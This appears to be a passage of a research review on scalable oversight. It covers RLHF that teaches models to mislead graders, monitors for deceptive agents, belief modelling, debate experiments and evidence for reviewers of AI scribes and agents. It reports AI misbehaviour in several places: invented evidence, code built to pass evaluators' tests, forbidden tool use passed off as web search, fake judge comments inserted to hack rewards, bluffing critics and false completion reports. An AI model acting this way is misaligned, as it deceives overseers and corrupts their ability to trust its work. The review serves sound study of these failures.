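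Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing. In one case, the trained version supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. In the programming task, one program from the trained model passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. Yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's program failed the first one. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on tests.

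The time-limited evaluators judged the results but did not supply the rewards. For programming, Wen and colleagues chose to reward passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on similar ones. The programming result therefore shows what happens when developers train a model on a narrow check that resembles the ones people use. When the researchers rewarded correct outputs instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less, so the flawed rewards probably caused the misleading behavior.

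The evaluators in the question task also had the whole passage, so they lacked time more than information. Li and colleagues' experiments are closer to the software example, because the grader could not see what the models did. They trained three small language models to answer questions by searching the web, and gave them a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. The reward depended only on the outcome. Before training, the models used the forbidden tool on fewer than 1% of questions. Afterwards they used it on at least 99.7%, and on 5% to 15% of questions they presented the result as an ordinary web search.

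Li and colleagues write that training drove deception to nearly 100% in all three of their tasks, but their figures don't support this for two of them. In a role-playing task, where the agent had a mistake or a bad motive to hide, deception rose from 88% to 93% in one model but fell from 81% to 77% in another and from 69% to 31% in the largest. In a shopping task, the trained agents used restricted tools about once per attempt, less often than before training.

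As a remedy, the researchers trained a monitor, a second language model that read the whole log and quoted evidence of any deception. An agent lost reward if a program found the quotations in the log and another model judged that they supported the accusation. Forbidden tool use on the search task fell to zero, and the agents correctly answered between 38% and 47% of questions within the rules, compared with between 16% and 33% before any of this training.

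The monitor needed continual training as well as the full log. When the researchers kept the monitor fixed, the agents still used the forbidden tool on 25% to 97% of questions. The quotation check was also essential. Without it, about half of the monitor's unfounded accusations got through, and use of the forbidden tool stayed near 100%.

These results make it plausible that outcome-based rewards contribute to coding agents' false claims about files they never opened. They do not prove it, because the experiments used much smaller models and gave them an unusually tempting shortcut.

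### Modelling what the grader believes

A developer who knew what the grader believed could account for the mistake in training. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) explains this with the robot hand. If graders approve of a hovering hand because they think it has grasped the ball, their approval is evidence that they value grasping. The developer can then reward real grasps instead of hovering.

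Lang and colleagues tested this in four versions of the software tasks, using a simulated grader whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the grader's beliefs found it in three of the four versions.

The failure occurred in the CUDA task with 50% suspicion, where the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the option that hides errors. Suppose the grader sees this log and considers both cases equally likely. A success is actually worth 10 points either way. But if it were worth 0 points without the option and 20 with it, the average would still be 10, and the grader would make the same choices. A program that learned this false goal would train the agent to hide errors.

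We can state the general condition by letting D(*s*) be a change to the value of each run. The grader's choices cannot reveal the change if

Σₛ B(*s* | *o*) × D(*s*) = 0 for every observation *o*

"The ambiguity" is Lang and colleagues' term for the set of such changes that could come from rewards for individual steps. They prove that even unlimited feedback and a perfect model of the grader's beliefs determine G only up to this ambiguity and a constant. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, but some goals that fit the feedback can lead to even worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

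The NumPy task has no ambiguity, because the goal can be inferred from the grader's opinions of the logs. Only the log without errors is uncertain, since the agent may have stopped or installed NumPy quietly. Other logs with the same steps give the value of stopping, so the grader's opinion of the uncertain log then gives the value of the quiet installation. Without ambiguity, a small error in the model of the grader's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred goal.

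The result of three out of four therefore looks slightly better than it is. Only the two NumPy versions had a unique solution. The third success was a CUDA version with the same kind of ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attributed it to luck.

Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether the software works and whether the agent hid errors, since no real grader assigns a probability to every possible run of an agent. Each feature has a value to the grader, and each observation leads the grader to believe that certain features are present to some degree.

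Here is an invented example. One log convinces the grader that the software works and leaves them 50% sure that the agent hid errors, and they rate it 7.5. Another log also convinces them that the software works but leaves them only 10% sure about hidden errors, and they rate it 9.5. If working software is worth *x* and hiding errors is worth *y*, then

*x* + 0.5*y* = 7.5

*x* + 0.1*y* = 9.5

so *x* is 10 and *y* is −5. The developer has found out how much the grader dislikes hidden errors, although the grader never knew for certain whether the agent had hidden any. In the CUDA task there was only one kind of success log, which gave one equation for two unknown values.

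Lang and Forré call a model of the grader's beliefs complete if it removes the ambiguity. It does so, for example, if the features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features that the grader believes a run has after different observations. The observations don't have to come from real runs, so a developer could also simulate situations and find out what the grader thinks of them.

The developer also does not need to know exactly which features the grader uses. A complete model with a broader set of features is enough, if fixed weighted sums of those features produce the grader's own features in a way that fits the grader's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest taking the broader set from the internal representations of large pretrained models. A broader set is more likely to cover what the grader cares about, but it contains more unknown values, so determining them all takes more varied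 observations. The proposal is purely theoretical. Li and colleagues object that earlier methods of this kind required someone to specify the grader's possible beliefs by hand, which does not work for open-ended tasks.

Showing graders more may be easier than modelling their mistakes. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences of an AI's answer so that people can give feedback in hindsight. In the NumPy example, running a program that needs NumPy would show which clean logs meant success. But as the anaesthesia experiment showed, people with hindsight may judge a reasonable decision harshly because it turned out badly.

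### Real graders are less rational

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't make choices the way their formula assumes. They call the assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

The theorem about deceptive inflation and overjustification mostly holds despite this objection, because its proof requires only that training maximises an apparent score that differs from the true one. If graders like long answers for no good reason, an agent can still raise its apparent score by padding its answers. But showing those graders the whole run may not help, because they are not missing any information.

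Belief modelling depends much more on the assumption, since it infers people's values from their choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways in which real preferences violate the standard model. First, people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, for instance because different qualities stand out in each comparison, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Second, graders differ from each other. Comparisons between two answers can't reveal the mixture of preferences in a group of graders, which requires rankings of at least three answers.

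People may not remember what they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 such trials. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

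This suggests that many of these preferences are weak, and that a person's explanation is a poor check on their choice. It does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because an ordinary RLHF project would have stored the original choice. In the model of Lang and colleagues, a weak preference is harmless if it reflects a small difference in value, because enough comparisons would still reveal that difference. The harm comes when the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as how the page presents the answers.

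Wu also swapped labels at random before training reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered a model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer might well overlook. The average gap between a model's scores for preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. With half the labels swapped, picking the answer with the highest predicted score was no better than picking at random. Yet the predicted score of the chosen answer still rose as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen steady improvement.

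### Asking the AI what it knows

Lang and colleagues also suggest letting graders question the AI. In their model, the agent knows whether the installation failed, so a truthful answer would give the grader the missing fact, and nobody would have to model the grader's suspicion. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues described the general problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when its visible output leaves something out, which they called eliciting latent knowledge.

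*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main difficulty. A developer wants a direct translator, which reports what the AI represents internally. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which reports what a human judge would conclude from the limited evidence. The two give the same answer whenever the human would reach the right conclusion, so rewarding correct answers in those cases favours neither. When the human is wrong, a developer who relies on the human's verdict will reward the simulator and penalise the translator.

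Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024, but there are some encouraging results. Harris and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity could indicate whether a statement was true even when the model's text was misleading. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. An AI auditor then tried to uncover it. The most effective techniques supplied the first words of the model's reply and let it continue.

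In these tests the researchers had planted the secret themselves, but Wen and colleagues found that a method that works on planted behaviour may fail on behaviour that emerges in training. Their probe, a small program that reads a language model's internal activity, did little better than guessing at recognising bad programs from their own RLHF-trained model. A similar probe had been almost perfect at recognising bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Perhaps the RLHF-trained model had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, and so nothing to elicit. Similarly, an agent that discards an installation's error message and never checks the result may not know whether the installation failed.

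Harris and colleagues tried to improve a model's behaviour without reading its internal activity. The model's task was to check a user's one-digit additions, and training sometimes rewarded it for agreeing with wrong sums. During training, they told the model how easily its grader would accept a wrong answer. In the final test, they told it that the grader would not accept any. With these descriptions, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% without them. Results varied widely between runs, with the method working in six of nine and failing in three.

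Randomly mismatched descriptions gave no improvement (47.6%), so the developer still has to know how easily each grader is misled, much as belief modelling requires knowing what the grader believes. Debate needs no such description because it relies on an opposing AI to point out what the grader has missed.

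## Does debate help a judge who lacks the facts?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that a person who cannot tell whether an AI system's answer is right should also hear from a second system that has a reason to attack it. Each system gives an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side wins only if the other loses, so a system that notices a false statement by its opponent gains by pointing it out.

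The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and training AI systems to win debates should make them honest. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The outcome now depends on the passport, so the systems haven't needed to compare the beaches. A debate can therefore be short even when the full case for an answer would take far too long to read.

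Debate can save a judge a lot of work in mathematics. Suppose a system states how many of the first billion numbers are prime, which the judge has no time to count. The system must also state how many primes there are in each half of the range. The two figures have to add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The system then splits that half, and the process repeats. After about 30 rounds the two sides disagree about whether a single number is prime, and the judge can check that.

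Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with modest memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one system's answer can settle only problems in NP, whose correct answers come with a proof that is quick to check.

The judge in the prime-number debate has the information it needs but lacks time, because anyone can test whether a number is prime. If a judge lacks information, the debaters have to reveal parts of it, and the judge has to know that those parts are genuine. Irving and colleagues tested this with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. Each revealed three pixels, which it could not fake, to a third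 program that acted as judge and saw nothing else. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but sided with the honest program on 88.9% of the pictures when the debaters chose the pixels.

### Consultancy and sandwiching

Researchers test whether the opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. They usually make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

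Researchers also need to know the right answer even though the judge does not. Many use a design called sandwiching. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, describes its three parties: a non-expert, an AI system that can do the task but may not be trustworthy, and an expert. The non-expert works with the AI system, and the researchers check both against the expert's answer. The supervision method succeeds if the non-expert gets close to the expert's accuracy.

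### Hiding the story from the judge

A simple way to make someone an expert is to let them read a text the judge can't. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using QuALITY, a collection of long texts with multiple-choice questions. They chose old science fiction stories because a judge can't guess what happens in a made-up story from general knowledge. They picked questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that everyone with unlimited time got right. For each question, they kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

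The debaters read the story, while the judge saw only the question, the two answers and what the debaters wrote. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. Software highlighted the quotations so the judge knew they were word for word. A lone consultant got twice as much space. After each round the judge stated how likely each answer was, could ask questions, and either stopped or continued for a small penalty.

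The researchers published several transcripts, including a debate and a consultancy, both about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story *The Cool War*, sells small arms to two Cuban agents. The right answer is that he wanted to use the agents as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

The judge started at 50%. The honest debater quoted a report that the two Cubans had been arrested with a cache of arms and said they had been "framed by a fat little Russian". The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States", and reminded the judge that Russia and Cuba were allies in the Cold War. The judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer and asked whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov.

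The honest debater replied with a line in which Pashkov calls himself short and fat. The judge then leaned slightly the other way, but wanted to know how Pashkov had framed anyone. The honest debater quoted two more passages. In one, Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, and in the other, a guard reports finding the car and the invoice. The judge had also asked the dishonest debater for more of the scene where Pashkov sells the arms, and that passage shows him slipping the invoice into his pocket. The judge noticed that the dishonest debater had not contested any of this, and finished 99% sure of the right answer.

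The dishonest debater's quotation about the United States was genuine, but the argument was misleading because it left out what Pashkov did later. The honest debater corrected this omission error by quoting the missing scenes.

In the consultancy, a single adviser argued for the wrong answer with the same quotation. The judge was suspicious, asked what a dishonest debater would say for the other side, and requested the beginning and end of the story. The adviser mentioned the arrests but never the stolen car. The line about the invoice in Pashkov's pocket appeared in this transcript too, but the judge could not know that it mattered. After eleven turns the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and said the adviser might be hiding evidence.

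### How often the judges were right

Michael and colleagues picked those two transcripts because they were interesting, so they don't show how often debate succeeds. Across all the sessions with human debaters, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Judges also needed fewer rounds in debates than in consultancies (2.7 on average, compared with 4.0) and saw less of the story (3.5%, compared with 5.8%). Michael and colleagues estimated that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some of the questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

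Judges failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong. In the debates they got wrong, the most common reasons were that the honest debater had not used important evidence (46%) and that the judge had overlooked a clear argument (38%). These percentages come from only about two dozen mistakes in each format, but they suggest that an opponent is especially useful against omissions. AI judges often miss omissions even when they have the whole transcript of a medical visit.

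The judges' scores also took confidence and length into account. A judge who assigned probability *p* to the right answer and continued the session *t* times scored log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. The consultancy average was below the −1 a judge would get by answering 50% immediately. Judges in consultancies picked the right answer more often than chance, but the points they lost through long sessions and confident mistakes outweighed that advantage.

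The experiment was not fully controlled. The researchers started collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy until June, and the participants changed in between. The difference of 10 percentage points was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

### Why earlier and later experiments disagreed

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments with questions from the same collection and found that debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Their judges could read the story for 90 seconds. Each debater wrote an argument and, in one experiment, a single reply.

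Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons for the different results. Judges who could skim the story may have paid little attention to the debaters. The debates were so short that a false claim might go unanswered, and judges couldn't ask questions. The last reason now looks less likely, because in a later experiment, judges who could intervene in a debate were no more accurate than those who only read it. Nobody seems to have tested the other two separately.

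Results with AI debaters also varied. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 debated poorly, using less than half as many quotations as people did and often repeating them. It also lied unconvincingly, so an opponent had little to add. Judges of its consultancies were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, whereas dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time.

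In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. To make it more persuasive, they had it write 16 arguments for each turn and had another model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, and software again marked genuine quotations. The table compares the judges' accuracy in the two studies.

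| Who argued | Who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| AI (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| AI (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI (Khan and colleagues) | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered well over half of the accuracy the AI judge lost when it couldn't read the story.

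Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the advisers were. More persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is probably the best evidence for debate in these experiments. Ordinary RLHF also rewards models for convincing people, and Wen and colleagues found that it made models' wrong answers harder to catch, but here persuasiveness helped the judge when the adviser had an opponent. However, earlier training had inclined the advisers to be honest, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

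In 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, AI judges did better with debate than when answering alone if only the debaters could read the article. The results were mixed on tasks where the judge had all the information.

Debate beat consultancy in every task, but only when the researchers chose the consultant's side at random. Random assignment makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. Suppose an adviser knows the right answer 90% of the time. A judge who believes everything this adviser says will be right 90% of the time if the adviser chooses its answer, but only half the time if a coin toss decides it. When Kenton and colleagues let the advisers choose, judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debates than in consultancies.

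### When the judge has the facts but not the skill

A one-line quotation from a story can refute a lie about it, but refuting a bad argument about mathematics or physics may take much longer. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano found this in 2020 when they had people debate counterintuitive physics questions. The dishonest debater sometimes gave a long argument with many steps, and the honest one couldn't say which step had failed, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. Michael and colleagues did not find it to be a significant problem in their debates about stories.

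*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judges could see the whole problem, so the study tested a skill gap. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a critic (the same model in a different role) said whether it agreed. Neither had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, which avoids the problem of the artificially bad consultant.

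Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. The gains were 7 to 16 percentage points in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for spotting right and wrong solutions. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge was when it saw only the solution, which suggests that a critic needs this advantage to help.

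The judge also had to check what the critic said. In the successful pairs, judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves, for instance by trying an input that the critic said would break a program. In one unsuccessful pair, the researchers examined correct verdicts reached with and without a critic. The judge had worked through the problem in 67–82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those reached with one, where it mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

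Nearly all the improvement came from the critic's first message. Further rounds of argument left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairs, so one independent critique was almost as good as a debate and required fewer messages.

### Judges with opinions of their own

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten topics in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it paid for research into them and then lost interest. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The researchers tested members of the public, balancing each group so that about half already believed something false about the general topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

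The study collected 507 human decisions across five conditions. In the main debate condition, 41.3% of judges were right before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant gain. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Some of the debate group's improvement may be a return to the usual level, because the group started below the 50% that guessing would give. The two groups also finished about 9 percentage points apart, which could easily be chance with so few people. The percentages imply that there were 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group.

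The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and the larger AI judges had probably learned many of these facts in training.

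The human judges in this experiment lacked both facts that the debaters knew and the background to judge a technical argument, so it is hard to say which gap the experiment tested. Unlike the judges in the story experiments, they had no verified quotations to settle disputes between the debaters.

### Debaters who learn to exploit the judge

The experiments with stories mostly used models not trained to debate. Training gives a model many chances to discover what persuades a particular judge, including tactics unrelated to the truth. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this with competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, a weaker model, could see the problem and the solution, so it lacked skill rather than information. Its verdicts were the training reward, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure the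 results.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. It inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's visible reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The model's reward kept rising while fewer of its answers were correct.

In the debate version, the researchers trained the same model to solve problems and to criticise solutions. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy didn't decline later in training. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain at the peak is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more because someone without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

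This worked only because the researchers kept the critiques short, with limits of up to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The researchers think that training with debate will teach models to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. However, a word limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

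Some exploitation continued despite the limit. When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and keeping its replies under 50 words, the critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations and accusing the other side of misreading the problem. The judge was easily swayed, even though it could have looked up the real wording. Verifying quotations would have prevented the invented ones. Letting the other side reply made the judge more reliable, so extra rounds may help a weak judge more than the results of Elasky and colleagues suggest.

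A critic can also classify a solution correctly but fail to convince the judge. In another test, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict on both right and wrong solutions. The critic improved only slowly, although a similarly trained critic could learn to classify the solutions accurately.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that rewarding persuasion is the wrong approach. They propose a method in which two AI advisers look for the exact point on which they disagree and may change their positions. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate.

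However, Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers reason reliably and follow their instructions. If both advisers settle on the wrong answer, the judge will usually accept it. Their method seems better suited to honest mistakes than to an account whose author wants to hide something.

### What the quotations contribute

The judges in the story experiments could not read the full story, but verified quotations showed them a small part of it. Because the debaters were competing, each had a reason to find the part that mattered. A few passages can be enough, as they were for the AI judge that Kumar and colleagues gave only three source sentences per claim. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when judges can read the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than from better reasoning about it.

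Debate would still be useful when a record exists but is too long to read. If an AI agent claims to have read files it never opened, a second AI system with the execution trace could quote the list of files it did open, so the user wouldn't have to search the log. The same approach could work for a scribe's note if the hospital had kept the recording, or for a police report if the camera's video were available. Software would have to confirm that the quotations matched the record.

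A real account is also harder to judge than the questions in the experiments, which had two answers, one of which was always supposed to be right. A medical note contains dozens of statements, and both the note and the critic's version of the visit could be wrong.

Much less of this evidence applies when there is no record that both sides can quote. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that, without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. Irving and colleagues made the same point in 2018 with the example of a coin toss. Arguing about whether the coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever shows it.

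This follows from the formula for the best possible accuracy. Suppose two AI systems know what the patient said about allergies in the reply that the recording missed. If the patient has an aspirin allergy, the first system honestly says so and the second denies it. If the patient has no allergy, the second system is honest and the first lies. If the liar can always say exactly what an honest system would have said in the opposite case, the judge reads the same debate in both cases and has to give the same verdict. If the two cases were equally likely to begin with, the judge will be right half the time, however long the debate lasts.

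### Can a liar keep the story straight?

The argument for debate is that an honest debater can describe what happened, while a liar has to invent details that fit together under hostile questioning and can't always do so. Irving and colleagues describe an informal game in which two people see a photograph of a cat and one of them has to claim it is a dog. The honest player says that a small rectangle on the photograph contains the cat's green eye. The liar answers that it's a blade of grass. The honest player points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar needs another explanation.

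The digit experiment supports part of this argument. The judge, which saw only six pixels of each picture, was right 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% of the time when the liar could win with any wrong digit. Making a liar commit to one story early therefore helps, even when the judge sees very little.

A simple model shows how much contradictions might help. Suppose that the judge starts with no idea who is lying, that each round of questions has a 10% chance of catching the liar in a contradiction, and that honest debaters never contradict themselves. After ten rounds, the judge will have caught the liar about 65% of the time. If the judge guesses in the remaining cases, they will be right about 83% of the time overall, without any record of the events. But if honest debaters contradict themselves just as often, contradictions don't help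 the judge identify the liar, and accuracy falls to 50%. Some honest debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues did make false statements, because they had misread the story.

Language models may also be good at keeping a false story consistent. Most of the wrong answers that Kumar and colleagues studied were internally consistent but contradicted their source. Courts rely on hostile questioning too, but in the eyewitness experiments that Wellborn describes, it did little to expose honest mistakes.

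In the games that Irving and colleagues describe, there is a picture to check claims against. Each player of the cat game may reveal one pixel, so a player who could disprove a claim about a pixel's colour but lets it stand in effect concedes it. The players rarely need to reveal the pixel, because the threat of doing so is enough. Without the picture, a player could lie without being caught as long as they never contradicted themselves.

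The experiment by Carro and colleagues comes closest to a debate without a shared record, since the debaters had no verified quotations. Its judges finished at 57.6%, compared with 84% to 88% for people who judged debates between capable debaters about a hidden story. The two experiments used tasks and judges too different for a fair comparison. The facts in the Carro experiment were also public, so some judges may have known some of them. A better test would repeat the hidden-story experiment with the same debaters and judges but let the debaters invent quotations.

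It may also be hard to find a suitable opponent. A second AI system usually has evidence of what happened at a medical visit only if it has the recording, which it can quote. Without a recording, it can do little more than question whether the note is plausible. The patient was there and could contradict the note from memory, but the judge would then have only two conflicting accounts to go on.

An opponent who can't prove what happened may still know where the judge could look. Someone who disputes the aspirin allergy could point out that the patient's pharmacy has been dispensing aspirin to them for years. The judge can check that with the pharmacy without having to trust either side.

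## What must a reviewer be given to judge well?

The pharmacy could help with the disputed aspirin allergy because it keeps records that neither debater wrote. Other missing facts require other kinds of evidence, each with its own gaps and drawbacks.

| What the reviewer gets | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves hidden | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fuller recording | Inventions, and omissions of anything people said or showed | Anything that happened off the recording | Viewing time and privacy |
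| Links from claims to evidence | Claims that their evidence doesn't support | Omissions | Low, but readers have to use the links |
| Logs the reporting AI did not write | False claims about actions | Poor judgement during real actions | Length, and often technical skill |
| Another participant's account | Errors about things no device captured | Mistakes that both people share | The person's time |
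| A chance to ask questions | Claims that fail a check | Lies that no check can reach | Several rounds, each open to mistakes |
| Full observation of a sample | The overall rate of errors, including unexpected kinds | Individual errors outside the sample | High for each case |

### Recording what people show

Ambient scribes normally work from sound alone, as *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains. A patient who holds up a box of tablets may never read the label aloud. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a camera helps. Ten pharmacists wearing camera glasses recorded simulated interviews about patients' medicines. The researchers ran 100 of the recordings through an AI scribe built on Google's Gemini, once with video and once with sound only, and compared 2,160 details with pharmacists'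 own entries.

| | Video and audio | Audio only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct details | 2,114 (97.9%) | 1,750 (81.0%) |
| Omission errors | 10 (0.5%) | 358 (16.6%) |
| Commission errors | 36 (1.7%) | 52 (2.4%) |
| Strength and form of the medicine correct | 97% | 28% |
| Reason for taking it correct | 99% | 99% |

Video helped most with details printed on the packaging but made no difference for people's reasons for taking a medicine, which they say aloud. The drop in commission errors was not statistically significant.

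In this study, an omission meant that the scribe marked a detail as missing when it could be seen or heard, so a reader could notice the gap and ask about it. Most of the errors that remained with video were false entries, which are harder to notice. One recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies, and another recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg. The scribe also supplied images of the packaging and a transcript, so a pharmacist could check an entry without replaying the whole interview.

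The simulation favoured the camera because the patients always had their medicines with them, the lighting was good, and the researchers had refined the scribe's instructions using video. They also tested a scribe rather than a reviewer, but a reviewer checking a note against the audio alone would be no better able to recover a tablet strength that nobody said aloud.

### Linking claims to their evidence

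Few reviewers have time to replay a whole visit. Software can link each statement to the passage behind it, and a short passage is often enough, as it was for the AI judge that saw only three source sentences per claim.

The summariser in *Attributable by Construction* (2026) guarantees that every link leads to a specific passage in the source, but not that the passage supports the summary sentence linked to it. The software may misread the passage, fill in the wrong person or date, or find the same words in the wrong place. If a note says the mother had cancer when it was the grandmother, the link could still lead to the right moment in the conversation, and the reviewer would have to read that part of the conversation to see the mistake.

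A passage can also be too short. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a study with eight participants in which an extract from a police record listed John Smith as the involved officer under "use of force details" but didn't make clear whether he had used any force.

Links may also reassure the many people who never open them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which sources made people more confident in AI answers. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests clinical answers that quote their evidence word for word beside each claim, so the reader doesn't have to open a link. Neither design shows the reader where to start checking, because, as *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out, access to sources does not show which sentences are most likely to be wrong.

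To find omissions, the reviewer needs links from facts in the recording to places in the note, as in the fact-by-fact checks of scribes' notes.

### Logs and files the agent did not write

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu et al., 2026) presents an AI reviewer for agents that operate a computer. The reviewer's rules separate "attested" evidence, such as a saved file or a database entry, from "asserted" evidence, such as the agent's message that it has finished. The reviewer can use an assertion to decide which file to open, but not as proof that the agent saved the file. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the reviewer abstains.

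On Android phone tasks, this reviewer wrongly approved 7.7% of failed runs, compared with 15.4% for an AI judge that could not look for further evidence. On scientific software, the figures were 5.4% and 24.8%. The reviewer rejected about 80% of agents' false reports of completion, but it left between 18% and 30% of runs undecided, depending on the type of task.

An ordinary program can judge even better when a developer knows in advance what to check. In *OpenComputer* (2026), programs that inspected the software's final state matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while an AI judge that worked from the log and screenshots matched them on 95.

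A reviewer with a complete record can still reach the wrong verdict. *AgentHorizon* (2026) describes a computer task of 195 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 received every step and judged the task a success, overlooking evidence that the run had published text nobody requested.

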